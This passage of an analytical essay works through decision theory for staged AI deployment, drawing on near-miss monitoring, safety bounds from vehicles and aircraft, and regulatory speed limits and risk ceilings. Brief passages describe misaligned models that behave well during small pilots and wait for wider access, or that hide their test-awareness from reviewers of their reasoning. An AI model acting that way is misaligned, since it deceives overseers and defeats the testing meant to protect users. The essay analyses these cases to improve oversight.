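| First stage, as a share of full scale | Value |
| --- | --- |
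| 0% | 1.80 |
| 25% | 3.52 |
| 50% | 4.42 |
| 65% | 4.57 |
| 100% | 3.80 |

The best first stage is 65.4 percent of full scale. The draft's printed formula gives 87 percent, which doesn't maximise the draft's expression for the planner's payoff, though a developer that used it would lose only 0.3. With a prior below 5.5 percent, the developer should start at full scale. With a prior between 10 and 11.8 percent, it should start at no less than a little over 40 percent of full scale, although it wouldn't deploy at all without the prospect of learning.

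Now suppose that evidence comes with time instead, and that a period of research has a probability λ of exposing a failing model, however widely the model is used. With irreversible adoption, each extra unit of first-period use is worth 2.0 − 6.48 × λ. This is negative if λ is above 30.9 percent, so the developer should wait in that case and deploy at full scale if λ is lower. A partial first stage is never best, because wider use produces no more evidence.

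Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* presents Gans's result as reversing the precautionary argument. That is true when adoption is reversible. But with irreversible adoption and an 8 percent prior, the prospect of learning still makes the developer more cautious, because without it the developer would deploy at full scale from the start.

### How much a small stage can teach

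Gans's (2024) commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, but his model gives them little support. Suppose adoption is reversible, the prior probability of failure is 15 percent, and deploying is worthwhile only if that probability falls to 10 percent. A stage below 37 percent of full scale can't change the later decision, because the probability stays above 10 percent even if no harm appears. Any stage below 63 percent is worse than not deploying. Under these assumptions, the developer does best to start at full scale or not deploy.

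This follows from assuming that the chance of detection rises in proportion to use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume instead that early users add more to that chance than later ones. In their model, a test on a share x of the population produces information with probability (x / κ)^α, where α is below 1 and κ is the share at which information becomes certain. If κ is 10 percent and α is one half, a test on 2.5 percent of the population has an even chance of producing information. With these values, if the information would settle whether alignment works, the best first stage in the irreversible case falls from 65 to 10 percent of full scale, and its value rises from 4.57 to 7.83.

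Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversibility more simply than Gans does, by giving the second period no weight. Learning then has no value, and a regulator should just permit or forbid the release. Their treatment leaves out the case of a developer that can't undo a small release but can still decide against a bigger one.

How fast a stage teaches should depend on how often a failing model fails in a way that the developer would notice. Let c be the number of noticeable failures one would expect from such a model in the first period at full scale. If they occur independently, a stage of size x has a probability of 1 − e^(−c × x) of showing at least one. In the irreversible case at an 8 percent prior, this gives:

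| Noticeable failures expected at full scale | Best first stage | Chance that the stage exposes a failing model | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5% | 99% | 8.0 |
| 10 | 25% | 92% | 6.8 |
| 1 | 66% | 48% | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 10% | 3.8 |

Staging is most valuable when a failing model often shows signs of failure. In the bottom row, the developer should skip the small stage because it would delay the benefits and catch almost nothing. Skipping it doesn't mean the release is safe, since the developer deploys only because its prior is below 10 percent. At 12 percent, it should hold the model back.

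Better monitoring can move a developer up the table. If only one noticeable failure in ten currently reaches the people who decide, fixing the reporting would raise c from 1 to 10, add 2.6 to the value and reduce the number of people exposed at first.

### When a pilot beats waiting

A developer may have some chance of learning without deployment and a better chance with it. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, compares a pilot with waiting from the point of view of a company adopting AI. The company can deploy now, wait a period to see how the technology improves, or pay for a pilot that teaches it to use AI better. After waiting or running a pilot, it deploys only if doing so is profitable. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when:

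discounted expected value of the skill it builds > cost of the pilot

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a pilot. Suppose a pilot costs 1 and builds skill that will add 2 to next period's profit, but only if the company then deploys. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 60 percent chance of deploying, the skill is worth 1.08, so the pilot is just worthwhile. At a 50 percent chance, the skill is worth 0.90, and the company should wait. Tewari also finds that rapid progress can favour pilots over full deployment, since a company that commits today may capture only part of next year's improvement.

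Tewari works for a venture capital firm, and the paper presents a theoretical model of business investment, not alignment. The model assumes that a company can lose no more than the cost of the pilot. An AI developer also has to count the expected harm to users and outsiders, which can exceed that cost.

The comparison still applies to the main example. In Gans's irreversible case, the best first stage is worth 4.57, and waiting is worth 1.8 + 6.48 × λ. Waiting is better only if a period of research would expose more than 43 percent of failing models. If a test on 10 percent of users would show conclusively whether the model fails, that threshold rises to 93 percent. If research before deployment would reveal nothing, waiting is worth 1.8, the value of the same uninformed release one period later.

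### Building confidence from safe operation

If the first stage reveals no failure, developers need to know how much that should reassure them. Engineers have studied this question at length for self-driving cars, where fatal crashes are so rare that a car can drive a long way before anyone knows whether it is safe.

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, as the 3/n rule also implies. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or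 about 400 years for the same fleet.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day for 250 days a year, they would cover the 275 million miles in a little over five months and 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a fair objection to the number of years, but a larger fleet wouldn't reduce the harm done in collecting the evidence. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would kill about 96 people over 8.8 billion miles, whatever the size of the fleet.

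Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving can't establish safety by itself. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests combining test-driving with what engineers know before the cars reach the road, such as the results of checking a simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop.

Even a small doubt about such prior knowledge can account for most of the estimated risk. In slides for a workshop, Strigini (2025) considers a system whose safety proof implies a one in 10 million chance of an accident per mission. If there is a 10 percent chance that the proof is wrong, and the true risk would then be one in 100, the overall risk is about one in 1,000. After 300 missions without an accident, the estimated risk falls to about one in 18,000, because a system with the higher risk would probably have had an accident by then.

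Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, use this effect to plan a rollout. They look for a scale of operation small enough to keep the risk acceptable, then use the record from that operation to justify a larger scale. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the method as setting a conservative limit on the risk over a limited future period rather than over the system's whole life.

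In the main example of such a limit, there is a 92 percent chance that the model will never fail seriously and an 8 percent chance that it fails at a constant but unknown rate. The developer doesn't want to guess the rate, so it assumes the one that makes the next stage most dangerous, given that there have been no serious failures yet.

| Size of the next stage, compared with all use so far | Highest chance of a serious failure in the next stage |
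| --- | --- |
| One tenth | 0.3% |
| Equal | 2.1% |
| 10 times | 5.8% |
| 100 times | 7.6% |

The limit depends on the ratio of new conversations to past ones, not on their absolute number. After a million clean conversations, the chance of a serious failure in the next million is at most 2.1 percent, and the same limit applies to the next billion after a billion clean ones. If the developer jumps to a hundred times its experience, the clean record barely lowers the limit from the original 8 percent. The first stage has no record, so the decision to begin it has to be justified entirely by testing and other earlier evidence.

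Airliners are deployed in a similar way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that aircraft in the Airbus A320 series had flown more than 62 million times, while flight tests before certification might provide only a thousand flights. Those tests can't give a regulator enough evidence to predict safety over the whole life of an aircraft type. The regulator needs confidence only that a small fleet will be safe for its first six months. Evidence from those months then supports confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet.

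AI products are less stable, because developers often update a model or give it new tools during a rollout. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* warns that a constant failure rate is a suitable assumption only when the vehicle and its conditions stay the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much an old record helps when a self-driving car moves to a new, somewhat easier setting. With 200 clean trials in the new setting, conservative confidence in the car is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 clean trials from the old setting raises it to 89.9 percent, but the gain levels off, so a much longer old record would add little. Similarly, a million safe summaries give some reassurance about a model that is about to manage servers, but ten million would probably not give much more.

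### Designing a stage

A stage's users must resemble later users if the stage is to help the developer decide whether to expand. But the developer also wants to begin where a failure would do little damage. Physicists face this conflict when they start up a particle accelerator. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, recommends beginning in conditions where the credible consequences are smaller or recovery is easier, and widening those conditions as measurements confirm the design. It adds that operators should not relax the normal rules during start-up, and may need tighter limits than in later operation.

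A developer can limit how many people use an AI model, what it may do for them, and how long it may work without supervision. Failures are easier to notice and correct if the first users are experienced and have agreed to report problems. But these users may behave differently from lonely teenagers or careless administrators, so the developer should add such groups in later stages and not assume that the first stage covered them. Changing one limit at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a new failure. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave limited access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a restricted first stage. They regard it as the kind of test their model predicts, designed to produce information about risks before any wider deployment.

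The developer should also decide in advance which events it will count. Serious harm is too rare in a small stage to be a good signal, and it comes too late to serve as a warning. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that companies must monitor and respond to near misses as well as accidents. If near misses are much more common than losses, the company can find and correct the causes of near misses faster than losses occur.

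Counting near misses also makes it possible to work out how long a stage should last. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a small group of users would see an average of one near miss a month from a sound model and four from a failing one. The developer starts at 8 percent and stops the expansion if the count raises the probability of failure above 10 percent:

| Length of stage | Stop at | Failing models stopped | Sound models stopped | Value before costs |
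| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 3 near misses | 76% | 8% | 4.7 |
| 2 months | 5 near misses | 90% | 5% | 6.0 |
| 3 months | 7 near misses | 95% | 3% | 6.6 |

The values come from the formula for an imperfect test and leave out the delay and any harm during the stage. If each month of delay loses about 0.77, as in the earlier example of a model with a twelve-month life, the second month is worth having and the third isn't. The small group's benefits slightly reduce the loss from delay, and any harm to the group increases it.

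Some harms take longer than a two-month stage to appear. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the harm people see in the first period equals the long-run harm plus a random error, so a good result in a short test doesn't rule out later damage. Gans gives the example of AI in schools, which may demotivate students at first but provide personal tuition later. Such a stage could make AI in schools look either better or worse than it turns out to be.

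A developer should set a stopping rule before the first result arrives. Otherwise it has to decide afterward how much weight to give a warning, as OpenAI did with its testers' unease about GPT-4o. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives a more definite example, for an aircraft that uses machine learning to steer on the ground. One of the aircraft's safeguards must switch off the machine-learning system when that system fails. The safeguard passes if it wrongly leaves the system on no more than twice in at least ten taxiing operations.

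A definite rule can still be weak. If that safeguard failed half the time, it would have about a 5 percent chance of passing over ten operations, which seems reasonable, but if it failed 30 percent of the time, it would have a 38 percent chance. The rule may be adequate for one safeguard among several, but a developer relying on a single count to approve a general release would need many more trials. The developer should also name the person who will stop the expansion if the count reaches the limit, because commercial pressure to continue will be strongest when the evidence turns bad.

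### Failures that a small stage can miss

Some failures appear only when a model has many users or runs as many copies. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages with each other, which a trial of a single agent could not have revealed. Gans mentions a social media algorithm that has harmless short-term effects but changes people's behaviour more broadly once it is widely used. Assessing a pilot by its failure rate per user would miss both. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots and other AI-controlled machines, treats the claim that pilot evidence describes the whole fleet as an assumption that operators must recheck at deployment.

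A misaligned model may also behave well in a small stage because it has little to gain there. In the earlier case, the best first stage was 25 percent of full scale and exposed 92 percent of failing models, so after a clean result the developer would put the probability of failure at 0.7 percent. If half of all failing models wait for wider access before doing anything wrong, the stage exposes only 46 percent of failing models, and the true probability after a clean result is 4.5 percent. The developer in the main example should expand at either probability. With a loss of 990 and a break-even probability of 1 percent, a developer relying on the 0.7 percent estimate would expand when it should stop.

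Enlarging the stage doesn't solve this problem unless it gives a misaligned model the kind of opportunity that would trigger its misbehavior. A developer could give a few users' copies of the model the same powerful access it plans to give everyone later, but a misaligned model could then do much more damage.

That damage may not shrink with the number of users. Gans assumes that it shrinks in proportion, so a stage at 5 percent of full scale risks only 5 percent of the loss. Suppose that, in the earlier case where nine failures in ten cause a loss of 50 and the tenth causes a loss of 450, the larger loss is terminal and doesn't shrink with scale. If a terminal failure is as likely during the small stage as during a full release, the expected loss from the stage is 0.08 × (0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 450) = 3.78, while its expected gain is only 0.46. If all losses shrank with scale, the expected loss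 would be 0.36.

Gradual expansion has a further weakness against terminal failures. In the table based on Bishop and colleagues' method, the chance that something goes wrong in the next stage stays low if each stage is small. But a model with a constant failure rate will eventually fail if the developer keeps expanding, whether in two steps or twenty. Small steps help with ordinary failures because the first failure harms few people and the developer can then stop. After a terminal failure, nobody is left to stop the expansion, so small steps reduce the danger only if near misses or other warnings come first.

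## Deciding when the probabilities are disputed

Nobody has measured the probability of failure, the loss or a test's error rates for a real model, and informed people disagree widely about them. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a survey of experts and forecasters on the worst risks from AI, in which the 25th and 75th percentiles differ by a factor of about 100. A critic could fairly say that a developer who writes "p = 8 percent" is guessing, and that using the guess in a calculation doesn't make it more accurate.

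The objection is strong against quoting 2.0 as the value of a release, but weaker against using the same arithmetic to find out which guesses matter.

### Which unknowns could change the decision

Sensitivity analysis changes the inputs to a calculation and checks whether the decision changes. In the main example, the developer deploys, but it should not deploy if p rises above 10 percent, the loss rises above 115, or the gain falls below 7.8 while the other numbers stay the same. The decision is fairly fragile, since a change of about a quarter in any one of the three would reverse it.

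Varying two inputs together gives a fuller picture. For each probability of failure, the developer should hold back if the loss exceeds G × (1 − p) / p:

| Probability of failure | Hold back if the loss exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 990 |
| 4% | 240 |
| 8% | 115 |
| 15% | 57 |
| 25% | 30 |
| 50% | 10 |

People can disagree about both the probability and the size of a loss and still agree on whether to deploy. Someone who thinks there is a 1 percent chance of losing 500 should deploy, and so should someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of losing 150. Settling which of them is right would not change the developer's decision.

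Changing one input at a time can also miss combinations that make the value of deploying negative. Deploying is worth 0.5 when p is 9.5 percent and the loss is 90, and 0.8 when p is 8 percent and the loss is 105. But when p is 9.5 percent and the loss is 105, deploying is worth −0.9.

To find out which unknown to study, the developer can work out what it would gain by settling each one before the release. Suppose p is equally likely to be 2 or 14 percent, which averages 8. If it turns out to be 2 percent, the developer deploys and expects 8.0. If it is 14 percent, the developer holds back and gets 0. The average is 4.0, compared with 2.0 without the study, so settling p is worth 2.0. Other ranges give:

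| Unknown | Two equally likely values | Value of learning which is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of failure | 7% or 9% | 0 |
| Probability of failure | 2% or 14% | 2.0 |
| Probability of failure | 0.16% or 15.84% | 2.9 |
| Loss | 70 or 110 | 0 |
| Loss | 30 or 150 | 1.4 |
| Gain | 5 or 15 | 1.3 |

The third row represents two forecasters whose probabilities differ by a factor of about 100. Learning which of them is right is worth 2.9, well below the 7.2 for perfect information, because the developer would know the odds but not whether this particular model is aligned.

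The two zeros in the table are for ranges where neither value would change the decision. In the main example, information was worth most when the choice was closest. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* shows that this holds for any utility function under quite general conditions, if the value is measured in units of utility. Developers may be tempted to study whatever is easiest to measure, such as how much customers would pay, even when no likely answer would affect the release.

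These calculations need new guesses, though, because somebody has to assume that 2 and 14 percent are equally likely. A critic who rejects 8 percent has no reason to accept that assumption either.

### When evidence widens the range

Some philosophers and statisticians conclude that a person with so little evidence should keep a set of probabilities, one for each view the evidence leaves open, rather than settle on a single one. This seems more honest, but it can make free evidence look harmful. Good's theorem, that free evidence is never harmful, assumes a single probability.

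Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give an example with two urns. Each holds ten marbles, and half of the twenty are black and half are white, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick an urn and draws a marble from it. The probability of black is exactly one half, so a bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white has an expected value of 1.

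Now suppose you can learn which urn the coin toss selected before you decide whether to bet. Either urn might contain any mixture of black and white marbles, including all black or all white. Learning which urn it was therefore widens your probability of black from one half to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. If you choose the option with the best worst case, you will refuse the bet and get 0. You can foresee this, so you would pay up to 1 to avoid learning which urn it was.

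The same thing can happen to a developer. Suppose half of all models mention in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. One researcher thinks every failing model does this, while another thinks none do, because failing models hide their suspicion. Both put the probability of failure at 8 percent before anyone reads the reasoning.

If the model's reasoning mentions a test, the first researcher's probability rises to 16 percent and the second's falls to 0. If it doesn't, the first's falls to 0 and the second's rises to 16 percent. Either way, one of them now thinks that deploying is worth 10 − 16 = −6. A developer that decides by the worst case will therefore hold the model back if it reads the reasoning, and will get 0. If it didn't read the reasoning, it would deploy and expect 2.0.

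Yet each researcher, working alone, would want to read it. The first would deploy only models that don't mention a test, the second would deploy only models that do, and each would expect 0.5 × 10 = 5.0. Bradley and Steele describe their urn example in the same way, as a committee whose members would each welcome the evidence if they controlled the later decision, but agree to avoid it because they don't.

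Bradley and Steele favour replacing the worst-case rule with one that rejects an option only if another does better according to every probability in the set. Under this rule, the developer may either deploy or hold back after reading the model's reasoning, and it can't predict which it will do. By the first researcher's estimate, reading is worth between −3 and 5, depending on what the developer does afterward. Not reading is worth 2.0, which falls inside that range, so the rule rejects neither option.

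They prove that this rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes permits doing so. They accept that result, which removes the most embarrassing consequence of using a set of probabilities. But a developer that didn't want to read its model's reasoning could still use the rule as an excuse.

Finding out what the evidence means would be more useful. If experiments on models with planted faults could show which researcher was right, reading the reasoning would be worth 5.0 − 2.0 = 3.0. When evidence makes a committee less certain, the members often disagree about how to interpret it, and they may be able to study that disagreement directly.

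### When aversion to risk makes a free test unwelcome

Ordinary risk aversion doesn't make free evidence harmful. Economists usually represent risk aversion with a scale on which each further unit of gain adds less utility than the one before, and Good's theorem still holds on that scale. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a different theory, in which a person can also care about how likely the worse outcomes are, beyond their effect on average utility.

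Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, explains how this theory can lead someone to refuse free evidence. A person begins with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. For a cautious person, the weight might be the square of the probability. Deploying in the main example is then worth:

−90 + 100 × 0.92² = −5.4

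This developer holds back at a prior of 8 percent, and deploys only if the probability of failure is below 5.1 percent.

Now suppose someone offers it a free and very strict test that clears one model in five, and 4 percent of the models it clears are failing. If the test clears the model, deploying is worth −90 + 100 × 0.96² = 2.2, so the developer will deploy. If the test doesn't clear it, the probability of failure is 9 percent and the developer will hold back. Before the test, the developer sees a 0.8 percent chance of losing 90 and a 19.2 percent chance of gaining 10, and values the whole plan at:

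−90 + 90 × 0.992² + 10 × 0.192² = −1.1

Holding back without the test is worth 0, more than taking the test is worth, so the developer turns the test down. Before the test, the developer treats a 19.2 percent chance of the gain as if it were less than 4 percent. Once the test has cleared the model, the developer treats a 96 percent chance as if it were 92 percent, and the release looks attractive.

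Ye credits the economist Peter Wakker with the general diagnosis that this problem affects theories that drop the independence axiom. Under that axiom, two plans that lead to the same result in some situation should be compared only on the situations where they differ. Plans to release or hold back a cleared model have the same result if the test rejects the model, but the cautious developer ranks them differently depending on whether rejection is still possible.

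Ye replies that gathering evidence only adds to the plans a person could follow, so someone who is certain to carry out whichever plan looked best at the start has no reason to prefer less evidence. The cautious developer could commit itself to holding the model back even if it passes the test, then take the test, and would lose nothing by doing so. The committee with the two researchers could agree to deploy the model whatever its reasoning contains, then read the reasoning, and would keep its 2.0.

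In both cases, though, the evidence does no harm because it no longer affects the decision. The developer must also keep to its plan even when it later comes to favour something else. That is hard to guarantee in a company, particularly if the plan was to hold back a model that has just passed a very strict test.

### What a test is worth and what one would pay for it

Risk aversion also makes it harder to compare tests. Two common measures of a test's value are the increase in expected utility and the buying price, which is the most a decision-maker would pay for the result. The two are equal for a developer that maximises expected value, but they can rank tests in opposite orders for a risk-averse developer.

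Abbas and Hazen, in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, work through the case of one company with two departments. Both use the same exponential utility function, 1 − e^(−x/ρ), where a larger ρ means more tolerance of risk. The first department can do nothing or take an even bet on winning or losing $1,000. The second can take a certain $1,000, or a gamble with a 90 percent chance of winning $2,000 and a 10 percent chance of losing $2,000. Each could learn how its gamble will turn out before choosing. With ρ at $3,000, the figures are:

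| | First department | Second department |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increase in expected utility | 0.142 | 0.123 |
| Buying price | $458 | $623 |

The first department's information adds more utility, but the second department would pay more for its own. The second department already expects to do well, so on this scale an extra dollar adds less to its utility, and a small increase in utility can correspond to a large sum of money. The two rankings conflict whenever ρ is between about $2,200 and $4,850.

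Abbas and Hazen prove that the two measures always agree across different decisions only if the company is risk-neutral. Within one decision, they also agree if the utility function is exponential. A developer may therefore get the same ranking from both measures when choosing between two tests of the same model, but different rankings when dividing a testing budget among several models.

Gruet (2026), in *Your Company Could be Buying the Wrong Information*, quotes Abbas as saying that most people measure the value of information by the increase in expected utility, partly because it is easier to calculate. He recommends asking each division what it would pay for the information. If the utility function is linear or exponential, and a division's payoffs are independent of the rest of the company's, the division and the whole company will arrive at the same price. That independence is doubtful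 for AI models, because two models trained by the same method may well fail together. A company that adds up its divisions' separate prices could then pay twice for much the same evidence.

### A limit on how fast to expand

None of these methods helps much if the people setting the rules don't know what the developer knows or how much it cares about harm to others. One approach is to look for the rule that does best in the worst case.

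Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) model a regulator that can't predict what a company will learn while it develops a technology. At every stage, the company may become just optimistic enough to continue, even though the regulator would stop if it held the same beliefs. This is likely when disasters are rare, because each month without one makes the technology look slightly safer. In the model, a tax that rises in proportion to development doesn't protect against this, and the worst outcome under such a tax can be arbitrarily bad. A hard limit on development does protect against it, and the regulator can adjust the limit as it learns more.

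*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the analysis to a company that learns both from a technology's use and from waiting. The two can interact, since a side effect may show up only after many people have used the technology for long enough. At each date, the company chooses how far to scale the technology up, and it can never scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad, and a larger scale increases society's gain if it is good and society's loss if it is bad.

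At each date, the regulator uses the evidence it has to work out the scale at which it would deploy the technology if it were in control, and makes that the company's limit. The limit rises when the news is good and stays the same when the news is bad.

The first theorem is that no other rule gives society a better guarantee, whatever the company learns privately and however much keener than society it is to expand. In the worst case, the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no rule can beat the regulator's own choice. If the company knows more, it might stay below the limit. Because the company is always at least as keen to expand as society is, anything that makes it hold back would also justify holding back from society's point of view.

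The second theorem concerns whether the regulator would stick to its rule. If the technology has only a finite number of possible scales, then among the rules that give the best guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. The regulator has reason to replace a rule when an alternative is at least as good in every case still possible and better in at least one.

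The earlier two-period example, in which a released share of the AI model stays in use, roughly illustrates this, although it differs from their model in that evidence arrives only between the periods. The best first stage was 65 percent of full scale, which was worth 4.57 to society. A company that received the whole gain but bore only half of the loss would want to start at full scale, which is worth only 3.80 to society. Limiting the first period to 65 percent keeps the value at 4.57. If the company privately discovered that the AI model was failing, it would release less than the limit allowed, and society would do even better.

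The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The company has to be at least as eager as society, so a limit doesn't help if the company is too cautious. Scaling up has to be irreversible, which is truer of published weights than of a model the developer can switch off. The most important assumptions are that the regulator and the company start from the same prior, and that the regulator knows how much society would gain or lose. The worst case covers what the company might learn or want, but it doesn't cover p or L. Two regulators who disagreed about p would set different speed limits, and they couldn't use either theorem to work out who was right. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them.

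### Promising both safety and speed

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) instead considers uncertainty about how much protection a regulator gains by slowing development to give safety research more time. The regulator has to write its rule before it finds out.

The regulator promises to cap the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI. It also promises that each new level of capability will arrive at most twelve months later than it would at full speed. This deadline represents a rival that could overtake a developer that waited longer.

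A developer divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies the monthly danger from every later model by e^(−S). Gan follows the developer from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, this progress takes 18 months.

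Without any safety knowledge, the danger from operating the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. This takes at least 17.2 months if all computing power goes to safety and research productivity matches Gan's central figure. The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If research productivity is below 57 percent of the central figure (17.2 / 30), the developer cannot keep both promises under any rule.

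Gan then looks for a plan that does keep them. In this plan, called learn-then-replay, the developer devotes the first year entirely to safety research, then follows the full-speed development path exactly one year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the same capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving seven eighths available for safety. The plan works if research productivity is at least 69 percent of the central figure.

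| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out, compared with the central figure | Can it keep both promises? | Five-year value of services lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 57% | No | – |
| 57 to 69% | Unknown | – |
| 69% | Yes | 13% |
| 100% | Yes | 4.1% |

At 69 percent productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for full-speed development at the central figure. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services, including all of the first two years, because they get nothing until month 30. If the regulator can rule out anything below the central figure, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of learning at the start.

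Gan says that these numbers are judgments, not estimates. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the one year a rival would need to catch up. It also judged that a system of outside risk assessments would reduce the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats that system as a twelve-month pause and works backward to the central productivity figure. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger from a later model.

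Other people give much lower risks. Gan cites a forecasting group that puts misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan's thresholds stay the same with these figures only because the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk. If the ceiling stayed where it was, the dispute over the size of the risk would matter a great deal, because a full-speed risk of 10 percent would lower the minimum productivity from 57 to about 21 percent of the central figure.

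The ceiling also provides less protection than the 8 percent figure suggests. That figure assumes the developer follows the particular plan, in which the danger is far below the ceiling most of the time. A developer that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would run a 77 percent risk of catastrophe.

The plan also assumes that what researchers learn from the first model still protects people from the last one, so whether the promises can be kept depends on how well that knowledge transfers. If half of it stops applying along the way, research productivity must be above the central figure for learn-then-replay to work.

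Gan compares the ceiling with rules that fix how a developer divides its computing power. A regulator choosing between them has to decide whether it would rather leave the risk or the dates uncertain. Under the fixed rules, the dates are certain and the risk depends on how productive safety research is. If that research produces nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the limit only makes the developer operate each dangerous model for longer. Under a ceiling, the dates depend on the productivity of safety research instead. In Gan's simulation of a developer that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling, the delay is 12 months at the central value for productivity, 25 months at half that value and 52 months at a quarter.

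The table also shows that evidence raising the lowest plausible productivity from 69 to 100 percent would reduce customers' loss from 13 to 4.1 percent of five years of services. By that measure, research on how well safety research works would be a very good investment, although the plan with the smaller loss would leave more risk than the other plan at the same productivity.

### When the most pessimistic view decides

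The weakness of worst-case rules is that the most pessimistic assumption determines the result. Suppose nine advisers put the probability of failure at 2 percent and a tenth puts it at 15 percent. At 15 percent, deploying is worth −5, so a developer following a worst-case rule holds the model back, and would still do so if a hundred more advisers said 2 percent.

Evidence can also lose its value. If the model passes the test with 60 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms, the tenth adviser's probability falls from 15 to 7.3 percent and the developer can deploy. But if that adviser had started at 30 percent, a pass would lower it only to 16 percent. The developer would not deploy whatever the result, so it would have no reason to run the test.

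Gan's model has the same feature. If the regulator can't rule out that safety research achieves almost nothing, it can't promise to keep the danger below what the final model would pose without protection. To promise a lower ceiling, it has to judge some low levels of research productivity too improbable to consider, and the promise is only as reliable as that judgment.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) answer a related complaint by arguing that guarding against the worst case need not hold up progress forever, because the limit can rise as the regulator learns. This is right if evidence can eventually satisfy the regulator, but it doesn't help if the set of views includes one that no feasible evidence would change.

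A developer could instead choose the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best option. Deploying falls short by 5 if the tenth adviser is right, and holding back falls short by 8 if the other nine are right, so this rule favours deploying. But it also depends only on the extreme estimates. If the tenth adviser said 30 percent instead of 15, deploying might fall short by 20, and the developer would hold back.

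Counting the advisers equally gives a probability of 3.3 percent, which favours deploying. But nine of them read the same reports, so their estimates are not independent, and the tenth may have seen something they missed. The developer can ask how much weight the tenth adviser would need for the decision to change. With the tenth adviser at 15 percent and the others at 2 percent, that weight is about 62 percent. Whether the tenth adviser deserves that much weight is a much narrower question than what p is, and people can argue about it by examining the adviser's reasons. It still requires estimating the probability that the tenth adviser is right.

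## Allowing for rivals and for the developer's own interest

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about a release if they stand to gain or lose different things. The loss of 90 in the main example covers harm to everyone, but the developer will bear only part of it. The developer may also expect a competitor to release a similar model whatever the developer does. Either consideration can lead the developer to release a model it would otherwise hold back, and to skip a test that was worth running.

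### When the developer bears part of the loss

Suppose the developer receives the whole gain of 10 but bears only a fifth of the loss, through compensation payments and lost customers. A failure then costs it 18 instead of 90:

private break-even probability = 10 / (10 + 18) = 35.7 percent

The test with 60 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms is worth nothing to this developer. A flag raises the probability of failure from 8 to 34.3 percent, which is just below the new threshold, so the developer would release even a flagged model. When the calculation counts everyone's losses, the same test is worth 3.40. Learning the truth before release is worth 1.44 to the developer, compared with 7.2 when everyone's losses are counted.

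Developers rarely receive the whole gain either, because a useful model also benefits its users. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a single firm's incentives match society's when its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. A developer that receives a fifth of the gain, 2, and bears a fifth of the loss, 18, has a break-even probability of 2 / 20, or 10 percent, the same as society's. If it bore the whole loss but still received only a fifth of the gain, its break-even probability would fall to 2.2 percent, and it would hold back many models worth releasing.

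A company can't pay out more than it owns, and after the worst failures there may be nobody left to sue. So even if a court or a law sets the right share, the developer is likely to bear only a small part of the largest losses. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt a new technology too fast when they ignore part of the damage it could do.

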